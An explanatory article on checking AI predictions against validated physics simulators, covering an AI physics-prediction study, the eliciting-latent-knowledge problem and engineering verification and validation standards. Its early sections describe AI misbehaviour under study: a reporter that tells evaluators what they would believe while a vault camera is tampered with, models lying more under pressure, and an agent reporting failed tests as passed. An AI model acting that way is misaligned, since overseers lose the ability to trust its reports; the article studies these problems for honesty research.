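# Using validated simulators as ground truth to test the honesty of AI predictions

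## What does it mean to check an AI's honesty against a simulator?

A physics simulator is a program that computes how a physical system behaves from stated equations, inputs and starting conditions. Engineers use simulators to work out how a bridge carries a load or how air flows over a wing. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes a claim about a physical situation, people can simulate that situation and compare the claim with the result. Researchers call the trusted answer in such a comparison the ground truth. To validate a simulator for this use, they compare its results with measurements of the real system. The hope behind the proposal examined here is that checking an AI against a trusted simulator will help show not only whether its claims are correct but also whether it reports what it believes about the physical world, even where nobody can observe the outcome directly.

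*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple example of this comparison, in which a 0.2-metre cube sits near the edge of a simulated desk. In one scene, the cube's centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge, and the cube stays on the desk. In an almost identical scene, it is 2.9 centimetres past the edge, and the cube tips and falls. MuJoCo, a widely used simulator of rigid bodies and their contacts, computed both outcomes. The team included a pair of scenes only if MuJoCo put each scene on the intended side of the tipping point. For most tasks, they could also calculate the tipping point with a formula.

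They then took a longer series of pictures, in which the box moves across the edge in 30 small steps. They showed these one at a time to Gemini 4 Argon, a Google DeepMind model that accepts images and text, and asked whether the box would fall or stay. The full test had 480 pictures, including similar series for a block on a slope, a seesaw and a stack of blocks. The model predicted the true outcome for 74.2% of them, and its errors were concentrated near the tipping points. At the steps next to the boundary it was right 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and its accuracy did not exceed 90% until eleven steps away. It predicted a fall ten times for a box that stayed.

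Comparing those ten answers with MuJoCo's results shows that they were wrong, but not why. A model that saw that the box would stay, and answered "fall" for some other reason, would have produced the same ten mismatches. Some evidence that the model misjudged the scenes comes from a second experiment. When Luo and colleagues had the same model write code to measure the picture before answering, all ten errors disappeared, which suggests that it had been misreading distances.

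### The diamond in the vault

The proposal responds to a worry that more capable AI systems might lie about things people cannot see for themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the worry with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. An AI operates the building by searching over sequences of actions. For each candidate sequence, a trained model called the predictor uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system looks for sequences whose footage they would judge favorably.

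Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, and another might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a robber has left with the real one. The predicted footage looks perfect in both cases. But to predict the footage correctly, the predictor must have computed somewhere that the tampering happens. The theft is a latent variable, a fact that the person asking cannot observe directly. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to report the latent facts represented in its calculations.

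The obvious remedy is to ask the AI what happened. Christiano and colleagues add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Trainers reward the reporter for correct answers in simple situations, where people can be confident about what happened, and hope it will also answer correctly in complicated ones.

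Two very different reporters would come through this training with the same marks. Suppose the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space. A reporter that Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator goes through those points, finds the diamond, and puts the result into human terms: in the vault, in the robber's bag, out of the country. Its rival makes no use of the predictor's knowledge of where the diamond is. It takes the predicted footage and the actions, works out what a person watching would conclude, and gives that as its answer. Christiano and colleagues call it the human simulator. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prefer "evaluation simulator", since the evaluator need not be a person: it is an AI that answers whatever its evaluator would mark correct. (The name has nothing to do with physics programs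 such as MuJoCo.)

If the people labelling the training examples make no mistakes, the two reporters give the same answers throughout training, so their scores give no reason to prefer either. When the footage is misleading, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the evaluation simulator answers that it is safe. If the labellers do make mistakes, the evaluation simulator scores better than the direct translator, because it predicts human judgments and so reproduces the mistakes.

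A physics simulator looks useful here. Christiano and colleagues observe that using ground-truth labels instead of human judgments would favour the direct translator, provided the training includes situations that would fool an onlooker and the trainers have some other way of knowing what happened. A simulated vault would let them know, because the program holds the diamond's position at every instant, whatever the simulated camera shows.

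Christiano and colleagues did not think better labels would be enough. They considered labels from a human operator who plans the tampering and therefore knows about it. A reporter that reasons as well as it can within human concepts would match all of these labels, they argued, but would still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understands. A similar objection can be made to using a simulator, because a reporter could learn to predict the simulator's output, including its errors. Friedl and colleagues also prove that even perfect feedback on an AI's behaviour cannot guarantee that the AI is honest.

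### True answers and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues define a truthful answer as one that is true, and an honest answer as one that states what the speaker believes to be true, whether or not it is. Their formal version is short. Let Y stand for the fact in question, say whether the box falls. The answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if, for every other possible answer ŷ,

P(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | what the AI observes),

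where the probabilities are the AI's own, taken from its internal model of the world. Honest therefore means "my best guess". An AI that puts 51% on a fall is honest when it answers "fall", and nothing in the definition obliges it to mention how close the call was. It also follows that any AI can be honest about any question on which it has a view, while no AI can be truthful about everything, because none knows everything. Readers who come from philosophy should note that usage differs there: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) applies "truthful" to statements that the speaker believes.

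Truth and belief can combine in four ways. Take a box that in fact stays on the desk:

| | The AI believes its answer | The AI disbelieves its answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is true | It judges that the box will stay and answers "stay" | It judges, wrongly, that the box will fall and answers "stay" |
| The answer is false | It judges, wrongly, that the box will fall and answers "fall" | It judges that the box will stay and answers "fall" |

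In Jean-Paul Sartre's short story *The Wall*, a character makes a true statement that he believes is false. Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, tells his interrogators that his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes Gris is with his cousins. Gris happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. Ibbieta lied under the traditional definition, which requires only that the speaker believe the statement is false and intend the hearer to accept it as true, but a check against the facts would have found his statement correct.

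A simulator can show which row of the table an answer belongs to, but not which column. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a model states, what it believes, and what is true. It measures honesty by comparing statement with belief, and accuracy by comparing belief with truth. With a simulator, we can only compare statement with truth, which is neither of these comparisons. If the model holds a definite belief about a yes-or-no question, a false answer could mean that it believed the answer and was wrong, or that it knew better. A true answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have believed its answer was false, as Ibbieta did.

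Accuracy and honesty need not improve together. Ren and colleagues argue that many supposed honesty benchmarks measure accuracy. Among 27 models they tested in early 2025, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure to lie tended to fall (−0.60). These correlations may not hold for newer models. Still, a model that agrees with a simulator more often than its predecessor did may be better at physics without being more honest.

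*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between false and dishonest reports for software agents. In its example, an agent runs a set of tests, the log records a failure, and the agent reports that everything passed. The log proves the report false. To call it dishonest, Xiao and colleagues also want evidence of what the model had concluded when it wrote the report, such as a line in its reasoning text acknowledging the failure. Without that evidence, their verdict would be "inconclusive". Like the log, a simulator's output can show that a prediction is false but can't alone show that it is dishonest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" wherever researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true.

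Checking whether an AI's answers are true can still help test its honesty. Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments, if an AI is capable enough and in a position to guess the answer correctly, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. So if there is independent reason to think that a model knows how the box will behave, a false answer starts to look dishonest. The hard part is finding that independent reason, which the simulator does not provide.

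### What a simulator offers, and three ways to use it

The main advantage of checking against a simulator is that the result doesn't depend on the AI's account of itself. If people ask a model whether its last answer was honest, they don't know whether its reply is honest either. A simulator such as MuJoCo computes its result from masses, positions and friction, and another laboratory can rerun the same inputs to check it.

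Investigators can also change one input and rerun the simulator, which lets them look for patterns that a single question could not reveal. Luo and colleagues used this to build groups of four equally spaced scenes in which only the step from the second scene to the third crosses a tipping point. A model that follows the physics should change its answer at that step and keep it the same at the other two. Gemini 3.6 Flash, another Google DeepMind model, changed its answer on 61% of the crossing steps and 15% of the others. Eleven video-generating models showed no clear difference between the two kinds of step.

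People cannot judge some questions by eye. With the friction Luo and colleagues chose, a block on a slope begins to slide once the tilt passes 26.57 degrees, and few people could tell 25 degrees from 28 in a photograph. A textbook formula gives this angle without any simulation. The team had no such formula for the widest first gap that still lets a whole row of dominoes fall, so they found that gap by running the simulation repeatedly. A simulator is most useful for checking answers in cases like the dominoes, but its own results can't be checked against a formula there, so there must be some other reason to trust it.

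People can use the comparison in three ways, which carry different risks. One is to score answers, as in *The Flip Test*. The model answers a fixed set of questions, its answers are checked against the simulator's results, and the score isn't used to change the model.

Simulators can also supply training labels. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) generated random mechanical scenes, ran them in MuJoCo, and turned the recordings into questions, such as the speed of a block after three seconds. A language model earned a reward whenever its answer came within 5% of the simulated value, with no human labelling. After training on about 6,400 such questions, one model's score on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad rose from 19.8% to 25.2%. The training improved accuracy, but the reward depended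 only on the answer, not on whether the model believed it or how the model reached it. Aware of the second problem, the researchers discarded roughly 15% of their questions because a model could ignore part of the scene and still answer correctly. A simulator's errors can also do more harm in training than in testing, because the model can learn them along with the physics.

The remaining use is monitoring answers while a system is running. In *Mimir* (2026), a system for controlling irrigation, a language model proposes an action, programmatic tools compute its physical consequences, and the model can then revise the proposal. The loop stops when checking no longer changes the proposal or after a fixed number of rounds. A separate deterministic procedure then uses the proposal as a starting point, simulates a set of nearby alternatives, including no irrigation, and picks among them. This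 is a sensible way to avoid bad irrigation plans. It doesn't test whether the model believed its first rationale, though that may not matter for irrigation.

None of these three projects was designed to test whether a model was reporting its beliefs, and very little published work uses a validated simulator to do this. The evidence therefore has to come from related fields, including engineers' long experience of when simulators can be trusted, evaluations of AI systems, and research on ELK, much of which still relies on thought experiments about vaults.

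## How is a simulator shown to be accurate?

Before engineers validate a simulator against measurements, they verify it, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and accurately enough. The order matters because a faulty program can match the measurements by luck when one error cancels another. The US National Research Council's report *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) warns that it can be hard to know whether a model gets the "right answer for the right reason".

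Engineers carry out both stages for one output at a time, which they call the quantity of interest. A program may compute the average stress in a bracket accurately but the maximum stress badly, so engineers can infer little about the accuracy of one from the accuracy of the other.

### Does the program solve its equations?

Most equations that describe physical systems have no solution that anyone can write down, so a simulator approximates the solution. It divides space into small cells and time into short steps, and replaces smooth change with differences between neighbouring cells. In code verification, programmers look for mistakes in their implementation of this method by running the simulator on problems whose answers they already know.

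The tipping-point formulas in *The Flip Test* supply such answers. MuJoCo's agreement with them is evidence that it handles an idealised box correctly, but not that it would do the same for a real cardboard box with a crushed corner, because nobody has measured one. Luo and colleagues didn't need evidence about real boxes, since their scenes existed only in simulation, but anyone checking an AI's claims about real boxes would.

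Problems with known answers tend to be simple, and they leave much of a large program unused. Programmers get round this with the method of manufactured solutions, in which they choose the answer first and work back to the problem. Take a program that computes the steady temperature T along a heated rod. In suitable units, its equation is

−T″(x) = q(x),

where q is the heat supplied at each point. Normally the user supplies q and the program finds T. A tester instead picks a temperature curve, say T(x) = sin(πx), differentiates it twice, and finds the heating that would produce it, q(x) = π² sin(πx). The tester then gives the program that heating and checks whether the sine curve comes back. The chosen curve need not be physically plausible. It only has to exercise every term in the equations.

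Getting close to the right curve isn't enough to pass. The tester also shrinks the cells and watches how fast the error falls. For cells of size h, the error should behave like

error ≈ C × hᵖ,

where C is a constant and p is the order of the method. With a second-order method, halving the cells should cut the error to a quarter. If the error only halves, there is probably a mistake somewhere, even if the output looks reasonable. Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, ran this check on a simulation of air flowing through a hypersonic wind tunnel. An exact solution exists for that simplified flow, and their program approached it at the expected second-order rate.

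Without a machine-checked proof, a program can pass any number of tests and still contain a mistake. In its handbook on models and simulations, NASA (2026) advises programmers to repeat some or all of the tests whenever they change the code, since a fix in one place can break something elsewhere.

### Estimating the error of a particular run

A program without mistakes still gives approximate answers, because its cells have a finite size. Solution verification means estimating the resulting error in the run people intend to use. No exact answer is available for comparison, so engineers repeat the run on successively finer grids and infer the error from how the results change.

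The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial from a US partnership that develops airflow software, works through an example for the air inlet of a supersonic aircraft. The quantity of interest is the pressure recovery, the fraction of the incoming air's total pressure that survives the passage through the inlet. To four decimal places, the three grids gave these results:

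| Grid | Relative cell size | Pressure recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 4 | 0.9618 |
| Medium | 2 | 0.9685 |
| Fine | 1 | 0.9705 |

Each refinement halves the cell size, so the refinement ratio r is 2. The result changed by 0.0067 at the first refinement and by 0.0020 at the next. The rate at which the changes shrink gives the observed order:

p = ln(0.0067 / 0.0020) / ln 2 ≈ 1.74.

In theory the order should be 2. The NPARC Alliance attributes the shortfall to features of this flow and grid, such as shock waves and stretched cells. If the trend continues, the remaining changes add up to 0.0020 / (2ᵖ − 1), or about 0.0009, so an infinitely fine grid would give a pressure recovery of about 0.971. Engineers call this step Richardson extrapolation.

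They do not usually report the extrapolated value as the answer. They use it to put an error band around the fine-grid result, with a safety factor to allow for a trend that isn't perfectly regular. The usual band is the grid convergence index, which Patrick Roache proposed in *Perspective*, a paper on reporting such studies in a uniform way:

GCI = 1.25 × (|0.9705 − 0.9685| / 0.9705) / (2ᵖ − 1) ≈ 0.0011, or 0.11%.

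The safety factor is 1.25 for three or more grids. Two grids are too few to calculate the order from the results, so the recommended factor rises to 3. The calculation is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Restoring the fifth decimal place gives an order of 1.79 and an index of 0.103%.

The NPARC Alliance also checks that the grids are fine enough for the trend to hold. It computes a second index from the coarse and medium grids and divides it by 2ᵖ times the first. The ratio should be close to 1, and here it is 1.002. But p is calculated from the same three results, so the ratio simplifies to the fine-grid result divided by the medium-grid result. It will be near 1 whenever those two results are close, which makes it weaker evidence than it appears. Adding a fourth grid would properly test whether the trend holds.

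Refinement has limits too. Computers store numbers to a fixed number of digits, and *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* describes how the resulting round-off errors can build up on very fine grids until they exceed the error that refinement removes. Richardson extrapolation also fails at a shock wave, where the flow changes abruptly, although engineers still use it for quantities computed from the whole flow. A yes-or-no outcome such as "the box falls" is difficult for a similar reason, because it can't approach its true value gradually. With a program like MuJoCo, a tester could instead shorten the time step and track something continuous, such as the box's angle after half a second.

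The 0.11% refers to the difference between the fine-grid result and the exact solution of the equations. The equations may still describe the inlet badly, and refining the grid would not reveal this.

### Comparing the results with measurements

Validation is easiest when there are many predictions to compare with what happened, because accuracy can then be measured by counting how often the predictions were close. *Model Validation and Prediction*, a chapter of a 2012 National Academies report, gives the example of next-day high temperatures in Norman, Oklahoma. The National Weather Service's forecast was within 6°F of the actual high 90% of the time. Guessing that tomorrow's high would be the same as today's required a margin of 14°F to be right as often.

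Most simulators face a handful of measurements, each with errors of its own. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a standard for this situation, VVUQ 20, which covers fluid flow and heat transfer. ASME (2026) describes it as a way to quantify accuracy for one variable at one set of conditions, allowing for errors in both the simulation and the data. The engineer subtracts the measured value D from the simulated value S to get the comparison error:

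E = S − D.

E mixes several things together. Part of it comes from the equations, which is the part the engineer wants to know about. The rest comes from the grid, from inputs that nobody knows exactly, and from the measurement. If those three sources are independent, their uncertainties combine as

u = √(u_grid² + u_input² + u_data²),

and the error due to the equations probably lies between E − u and E + u.

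Suppose a simulator predicts that a metal plate is at 352 K and a thermometer reads 349 K, so E is 3 K. Suppose also that the uncertainty is 1 K from the grid, 2 K from inputs such as the plate's conductivity, and 2 K from the thermometer. Then u is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 K, and the equations are probably off by between 0 and 6 K. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability of this is about two in three, and a 95% range would be about twice as wide. An AI that predicted 350 K for this plate would disagree with the simulator by 2 K, which is too little to count against it.

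A careless experiment makes u larger, and a large u makes almost any simulator look compatible with the data. Agreement within u is therefore better evidence of accuracy when u is smaller.

Combining uncertainties by adding their squares assumes that errors are as likely to cancel as to add up. Roy and Oberkampf call this assumption "unfounded" for grid errors, which shift the result in a consistent direction. They would instead add the grid's contribution in full, which would increase u in the example from 3 K to about 3.8 K.

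### Comparing whole distributions

A single difference between simulation and measurement also can't show whether the simulator reproduces variation in the system itself. In Roy and Oberkampf's wind tunnel, air enters at about 1,200 K and cools as it speeds up to eight times the speed of sound. If it drops below 80 K where the test section begins, it can condense and damage the physical models inside. The entry temperature varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 40 K, so a good simulator should reproduce the spread of the final temperature as well as its average.

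To compare the two spreads, Roy and Oberkampf run the simulator many times with entry temperatures drawn at random. For each final temperature x, they record F(x), the fraction of runs that came out at or below x. This gives a smooth rising curve. They do the same with the measurements, which gives a staircase Sₙ(x) that rises by one tenth at each of ten readings. The area validation metric is the area between the two:

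d = ∫ |F(x) − Sₙ(x)| dx.

It has the same units as the quantity of interest, so engineers can read it as a typical mismatch in kelvin. In an illustration by Roy and Oberkampf, d was 2.89 K for ten measurements between 78.5 and 86.4 K. They made up the measurements by adding a bias and some noise to their own model. Most of the 2.89 K mismatch is a constant offset, since the measurements average 82.4 K and the simulator gives 85.3 K under nominal conditions. But d also measures errors in the spread, even when the simulator gets the average right.

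The metric is known to unfairly penalize simulators for scatter added by the instruments, which no simulator of the tunnel should reproduce. It can also be too lenient. If the experimenters did not record an important input, the simulator's prediction becomes a broad band, and any measurement inside the band gives a mismatch of zero.

### Random variation and lack of knowledge

The wind tunnel has another uncertain input, which doesn't vary at random. A thin layer of slow air lines the tunnel's walls and narrows the space for the flow. The effective radius of the test section is 0.14 metres if this layer is smooth and 0.13 metres if it is turbulent, but nobody had measured which it was.

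Risk analysts call run-to-run variation aleatory uncertainty and missing knowledge epistemic uncertainty. More measurements of the wall layer would shrink the uncertainty about the radius, which is epistemic, while more measurements of the entry temperature would only describe its aleatory variation better. The same quantity can be uncertain in either way, depending on the question. For example, if a factory makes parts that are nominally half a metre long, the length of the next part is random, but the length of a part already made is a fixed number that nobody has measured yet.

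Roy and Oberkampf give the entry temperature a probability distribution. For the radius, they give only the interval from 0.13 to 0.14 metres and don't say how likely each value in it is. Treating all the values as equally likely would imply a 50% chance that the radius lies in the middle half of the interval, and they have no evidence for that. It would also hide the worst case, because the radius is the same on every run. If the true radius is the one that produces the coldest air, averaging over the others makes the tunnel look safer than it is.

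Keeping the two apart takes more computing. Roy and Oberkampf chose ten radii across the interval, and for each one they ran the simulator with 100 random entry temperatures. That gave ten cumulative curves, and the outermost ones form a band known as a probability box. They widened the band on both sides by 0.86 K for grid error and by 3.27 K for the mismatch with measurements. (The mismatch is larger than 2.89 K because the tunnel was to run at a higher pressure than any of the tests.)

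A single run of this simulator gives 85.3 K, comfortably above the limit. The full analysis puts the chance of condensation between 0 and 25%, with 95% confidence. An AI that predicted "no condensation" would match the single run, but the full analysis could not confirm that prediction, and it could not rule out a predicted risk of 10% or 20% either.

Many statisticians would instead give the fixed but unknown radius a probability distribution. They use the Bayesian approach, in which a probability can express how strongly an analyst believes something. Most of the examples in the National Academies' chapter use this approach, although the committee says it does not mean to endorse it over others. It yields one probability instead of a range, which is easier to act on, but the answer depends partly on the analyst's initial beliefs. Intervals seem safer for checking an AI. They produce more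 inconclusive results, but they make it less likely that a correct answer will be marked wrong because of an analyst's guess about a wall layer.

### Why a good fit is not a test

Simulators often contain numbers that theory does not supply, such as a friction coefficient. Engineers adjust these numbers until the simulator's output matches measurements, which is called calibration. Calibration is legitimate and often unavoidable, but the resulting match does not validate the simulator, because engineers chose the numbers to produce it.

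Suppose a real wooden block starts to slide when a board is tilted to 28 degrees. In a simulator with a single friction coefficient, an engineer can reproduce this exactly by setting the coefficient to 0.53. But the engineer could have matched any other angle the same way, so the agreement is no evidence that the simulator treats friction correctly. A better test uses a measurement that played no part in the calibration, such as the time the block takes to slide one metre with the board at 35 degrees. The simulator predicts 1.2 seconds. Real blocks usually grip less once they are moving, and if the coefficient drops to 0.4, the real block takes only 0.9 seconds, which exposes an error that was already present when the simulator matched the 28-degree result.

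The more numbers engineers can adjust, the easier it is to make a simulator fit the data for the wrong reasons. NASA's handbook notes that a complex flight simulation may need hundreds of changes, and that one change may improve the match in one scenario and worsen it in another. The handbook recommends calibrating with part of the data and keeping the rest for validation.

Data held back in this way guard against overfitting, but not against faults that all the data share. If a stopwatch runs slow, it distorts both the calibration data and the held-back data, so the calibrated simulator will reproduce the error and still pass the test. A new experiment with different instruments is better evidence. Held-back data also stop being an independent test once engineers have used them to improve the simulator, because they have then become calibration data. Similarly, NASA wants engineers to decide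 before they see the results how much mismatch they will accept, so that a shortage of time or money can't influence the standard.

When a model disagrees with experiments, Roy and Oberkampf prefer to count the disagreement as extra uncertainty in the model's predictions rather than tuning the model to remove it. This approach suits a simulator used to check someone else's predictions, because tuning hides where the simulator's equations are weak.

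### What a validation claim has to include

All this evidence concerns particular quantities under particular conditions. The National Academies' chapter therefore includes a formal finding: "A simple declaration that a model is 'validated' cannot be justified." A claim of validation has to name the quantity of interest, the accuracy, and the conditions to which it applies. The committee also wants any reported result to include the main assumptions and the evidence behind them, so that people who rely on the result can judge it for themselves.

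If Roy and Oberkampf's measurements had been real, a statement for their simulator could read:

> This simulator predicts the air temperature at the start of the test section. We compared it with measurements at supply pressures of 7, 10 and 12 megapascals, with air entering at 1,200 K on average and a smooth layer of air along the walls. The area between the simulated and measured distributions was between 2.8 and 3.1 K. We estimate the grid error at no more than 0.9 K. We did not adjust the simulator to fit these measurements. It is suitable for uses that can tolerate an error of about 4 K in the average temperature. We have not tested it at higher pressures, with turbulent air along the walls, or for any other quantity.

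The last sentence matters most to anyone using the simulator to check an AI. The tunnel was meant to run at 20 megapascals, possibly with turbulent air along the walls, so the statement does not cover questions about its normal operation. Someone who read only that the simulator was "validated" would not know this.

### What the standards require as the stakes rise

Thorough validation is expensive, and several organisations have rules about how much of it a given use needs. NASA revised its *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) partly to separate the quality of a simulator from the quality of a particular result. The standard first grades, on two five-level scales, how bad a wrong decision would be and how much the decision depends on the simulation. A simulation's influence is "negligible" when there is ample test data from the real system and "controlling" when there is no other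 information. A controlling simulation is a clear candidate for the full set of requirements even if the worst outcome is only moderate, such as a minor injury.

On this scale, a simulator used to check an AI's claims about unobserved outcomes would often have significant or controlling influence.

NASA then grades the evidence from 0 to 4 on several factors, including verification and validation:

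| Level | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
| 1 | Informal checks of some features | The basic concept fits the problem and compares well with whatever reference is available |
| 2 | Documented checks of all features; most important errors meet requirements | Key outputs agree with data from a sufficiently similar system |
| 3 | Rigorous checks of the whole simulator; all important errors meet requirements | Key outputs agree with data from the real system in a representative environment |
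| 4 | Reliable methods applied to the whole simulator; all errors meet requirements | All outputs agree with data from the real system, across its full range and in its real environment |

NASA advises against combining the grades into one score, so excellent verification cannot make up for missing measurements. Its 2026 handbook describes a simulator that would reach level 4 for validation. The simulator predicts how much current the International Space Station's solar arrays produce when parts of the station cast shadows on them. It used a simplified model of the station's shape and largely ignored light reflected from nearby equipment, but its predictions agreed well with video and current readings from the station in orbit. Few simulators can reach this level, because it requires measurements from the real system throughout its working range.

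Medical device makers face similar expectations. ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018, still the current edition in mid-2026), or V&V 40, calls for more evidence when people rely more heavily on a model or when a wrong decision would have worse consequences. ASME has since added a worked example about the tibial tray, a part of an artificial knee. A simulation identifies which size of tray is most likely to fail from repeated loading, so that engineers can physically test that size. An error could lead them to test the wrong size, but they would not be relying on the simulation alone.

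The US Food and Drug Administration recommends a closely related approach in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), its final guidance for companies seeking approval. The guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms. It doesn't apply to standalone AI models, as MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* points out. NASA takes a broader view. According to its handbook, engineers can often assess an AI model that predicts a physical system much as they would a statistical model, provided they test it on data independent of its training.

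In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers may use virtual tests as part of their evidence, but they must show that the simulation tools are credible, which includes comparing them with physical tests. Besides accuracy, they must show that the tools suit the vehicle and the driving conditions, and that the people running them are competent.

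None of these documents provides a way to certify a simulator as trustworthy for every purpose. Anyone checking an AI's claims with a simulator that the FDA or NASA had accepted would still need to find out what the agency had accepted it for.

### Can anyone validate a model of nature?

Some critics think "validation" is too strong a word even with these qualifications. Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that it is impossible to verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. Groundwater illustrates their concern. Nobody fully records how water enters and leaves the ground, and geologists know the properties of the rock only where they have drilled. The system is open, meaning that its behaviour depends on things modellers leave out or can only guess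 at.

In such a system, quite different models can fit the same well readings, and errors within one model can cancel out. Oreskes and colleagues also argued that successful predictions can confirm a model to some degree but never prove it true, because a false model can make the same predictions. They thought models were most useful for exploring questions and challenging assumptions, and they worried that officials and the public would take "validated" to mean "true".

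The usual reply is that engineers need a model that is accurate enough for a stated purpose, not a true one, and measurements can support that more modest claim. In its chapter, the National Academies committee rejects the demand that nobody use a model until someone has proven it accurate, because it "can result in doing nothing when something should be done". The committee gives the example of climate models, which nobody is likely to prove accurate in every detail soon, but which could have serious consequences if ignored. It also rejects the opposite view, that a model may stand in for reality simply because it is the best available.

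The National Academies' committee agrees that "validated model" makes no sense as a general label, and that there is at most a body of evidence that a model will give results consistent with reality. The remaining disagreement is over how strong that evidence can be, which depends on the system. A box on a laboratory desk is nearly a closed system. Experimenters can weigh it, measure its friction and push it off the edge a thousand times, so they can make a strong case that a simulator predicts falls to within a millimetre of overhang. Nobody can rerun a century of groundwater flow, so a claim that a model is adequate for predicting one has to rest on shorter records and similar sites, and on an expert's judgement that they are similar enough. The committee acknowledged that nobody had found a rigorous way to measure that similarity.

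## How far beyond its tests can a simulator be trusted?

A simulator's validation domain is the set of conditions in which engineers have compared it with measurements. Its application domain is the set of conditions people want to ask about. Where the two overlap, the errors in past tests are a fair guide to the errors in new predictions. But people need a simulator most where nobody has taken measurements, so the application domain often extends well beyond the validation domain. Many of an AI's claims about unobserved outcomes will fall outside the validation domain.

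### Dropping a softball from 100 metres

The National Academies' committee illustrates the problem with balls dropped from a 60-metre tower. In its example, experimenters time a basketball and a baseball falling from 20, 40 and 60 metres, and a bowling ball falling from six heights between 10 and 60 metres. Their timings have a random error of about 0.1 seconds. The committee asks how long a softball would take to fall from 100 metres.

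Gravity speeds up a falling ball and air resistance slows it down. A standard equation for its speed v is

dv/dt = g − (3Cρ_air / 8Rρ_ball) v²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the ball's radius, and ρ_air and ρ_ball are the densities of the air and the ball. The drag coefficient C describes how strongly the air resists a ball of a given size and speed. For the sake of the example, the committee treats both g and C as unknown. It starts with wide ranges, 8 to 12 metres per second squared for g and 0.2 to 2 for C, and uses the twelve timings to narrow them.

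The softball prediction goes beyond the tests, which included no drops from above 60 metres and no softballs. The new ball may be the smaller worry. On a chart of radius against density, the softball lies inside the triangle formed by the three tested balls. The equation uses only the product of radius and density, and a softball's product falls between those of a basketball and a baseball. The softball is therefore an in-between case if the equation is right and one value of C suits every ball.

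But the chart leaves out the ball's surface. Air resistance depends on how smooth a ball is and how fast it is moving, so a softball may have a different drag coefficient from the other three, and its radius and density would not show this. The committee asks whether a rubber basketball would fall in the same time as a leather one.

The greater height makes any such difference matter more. Take a softball that weighs 188 grams and is 9.7 centimetres across, with g at its true value. The equation gives these fall times for two possible drag coefficients:

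| Height | C = 0.5 | C = 0.3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 3.08 s | 2.99 s | 0.09 s |
| 60 m | 3.92 s | 3.75 s | 0.17 s |
| 100 m | 5.43 s | 5.06 s | 0.37 s |

A single timing from 40 metres could hardly tell the two coefficients apart, because the resulting difference in time is about as large as the timing error. At 100 metres the difference is four times as large. So even a test with a real softball at 40 metres would leave the answer at 100 metres in doubt.

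A cautious engineer might trust the simulator only for the three tested balls and for heights between 10 and 60 metres, while a bolder one might accept any ball inside the triangle. The National Academies' committee describes both positions and does not choose between them.

### Correcting a simulator's errors

If a simulator is wrong in a regular way, engineers can try to measure the error and correct for it. The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan set out the usual approach in 2001. They treat each measurement as the sum of three parts:

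measurement = simulator + discrepancy + noise,

or, in symbols,

y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

Here x stands for the conditions of the experiment, such as the height of the drop, and θ for constants that nobody knows exactly, such as g in the example. The simulator's output is η. The model discrepancy δ is the error that remains even with the best θ, and ε is the random measurement error. Statisticians estimate θ and δ together from the data, usually assuming that δ changes smoothly as the conditions change.

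To show how this works, the National Academies' committee removes air resistance from its simulator. The simplified version still predicts the bowling ball's times well, but not those of the basketball and the baseball. The committee therefore adds a correction:

drop time = simulated time + α × height,

where α depends on the ball's radius and density, and is larger for less dense balls. The corrected simulator fits all three balls much better. It also gives an estimate for the softball, with a wider margin of error because there are no softball measurements.

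The correction has no physical basis, though, and this starts to matter at greater heights. A real ball that falls far enough approaches a steady speed, at which air resistance balances gravity, and a correction proportional to height doesn't reproduce this. Suppose someone chooses α so that the corrected time is exactly right for the softball at 60 metres, with C at 0.5. At lower heights the corrected time is off by at most 0.07 seconds, which is less than the timing error, so timings from the tower would be little help in detecting the problem. But the corrected time is 0.2 seconds too short at 100 metres and 2.5 seconds too short at 300 metres.

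The drag term in the first equation is also a correction to a gravity-only simulator, but it describes a real effect of air. The committee expects corrections with a physical basis to remain useful over a wider range of conditions.

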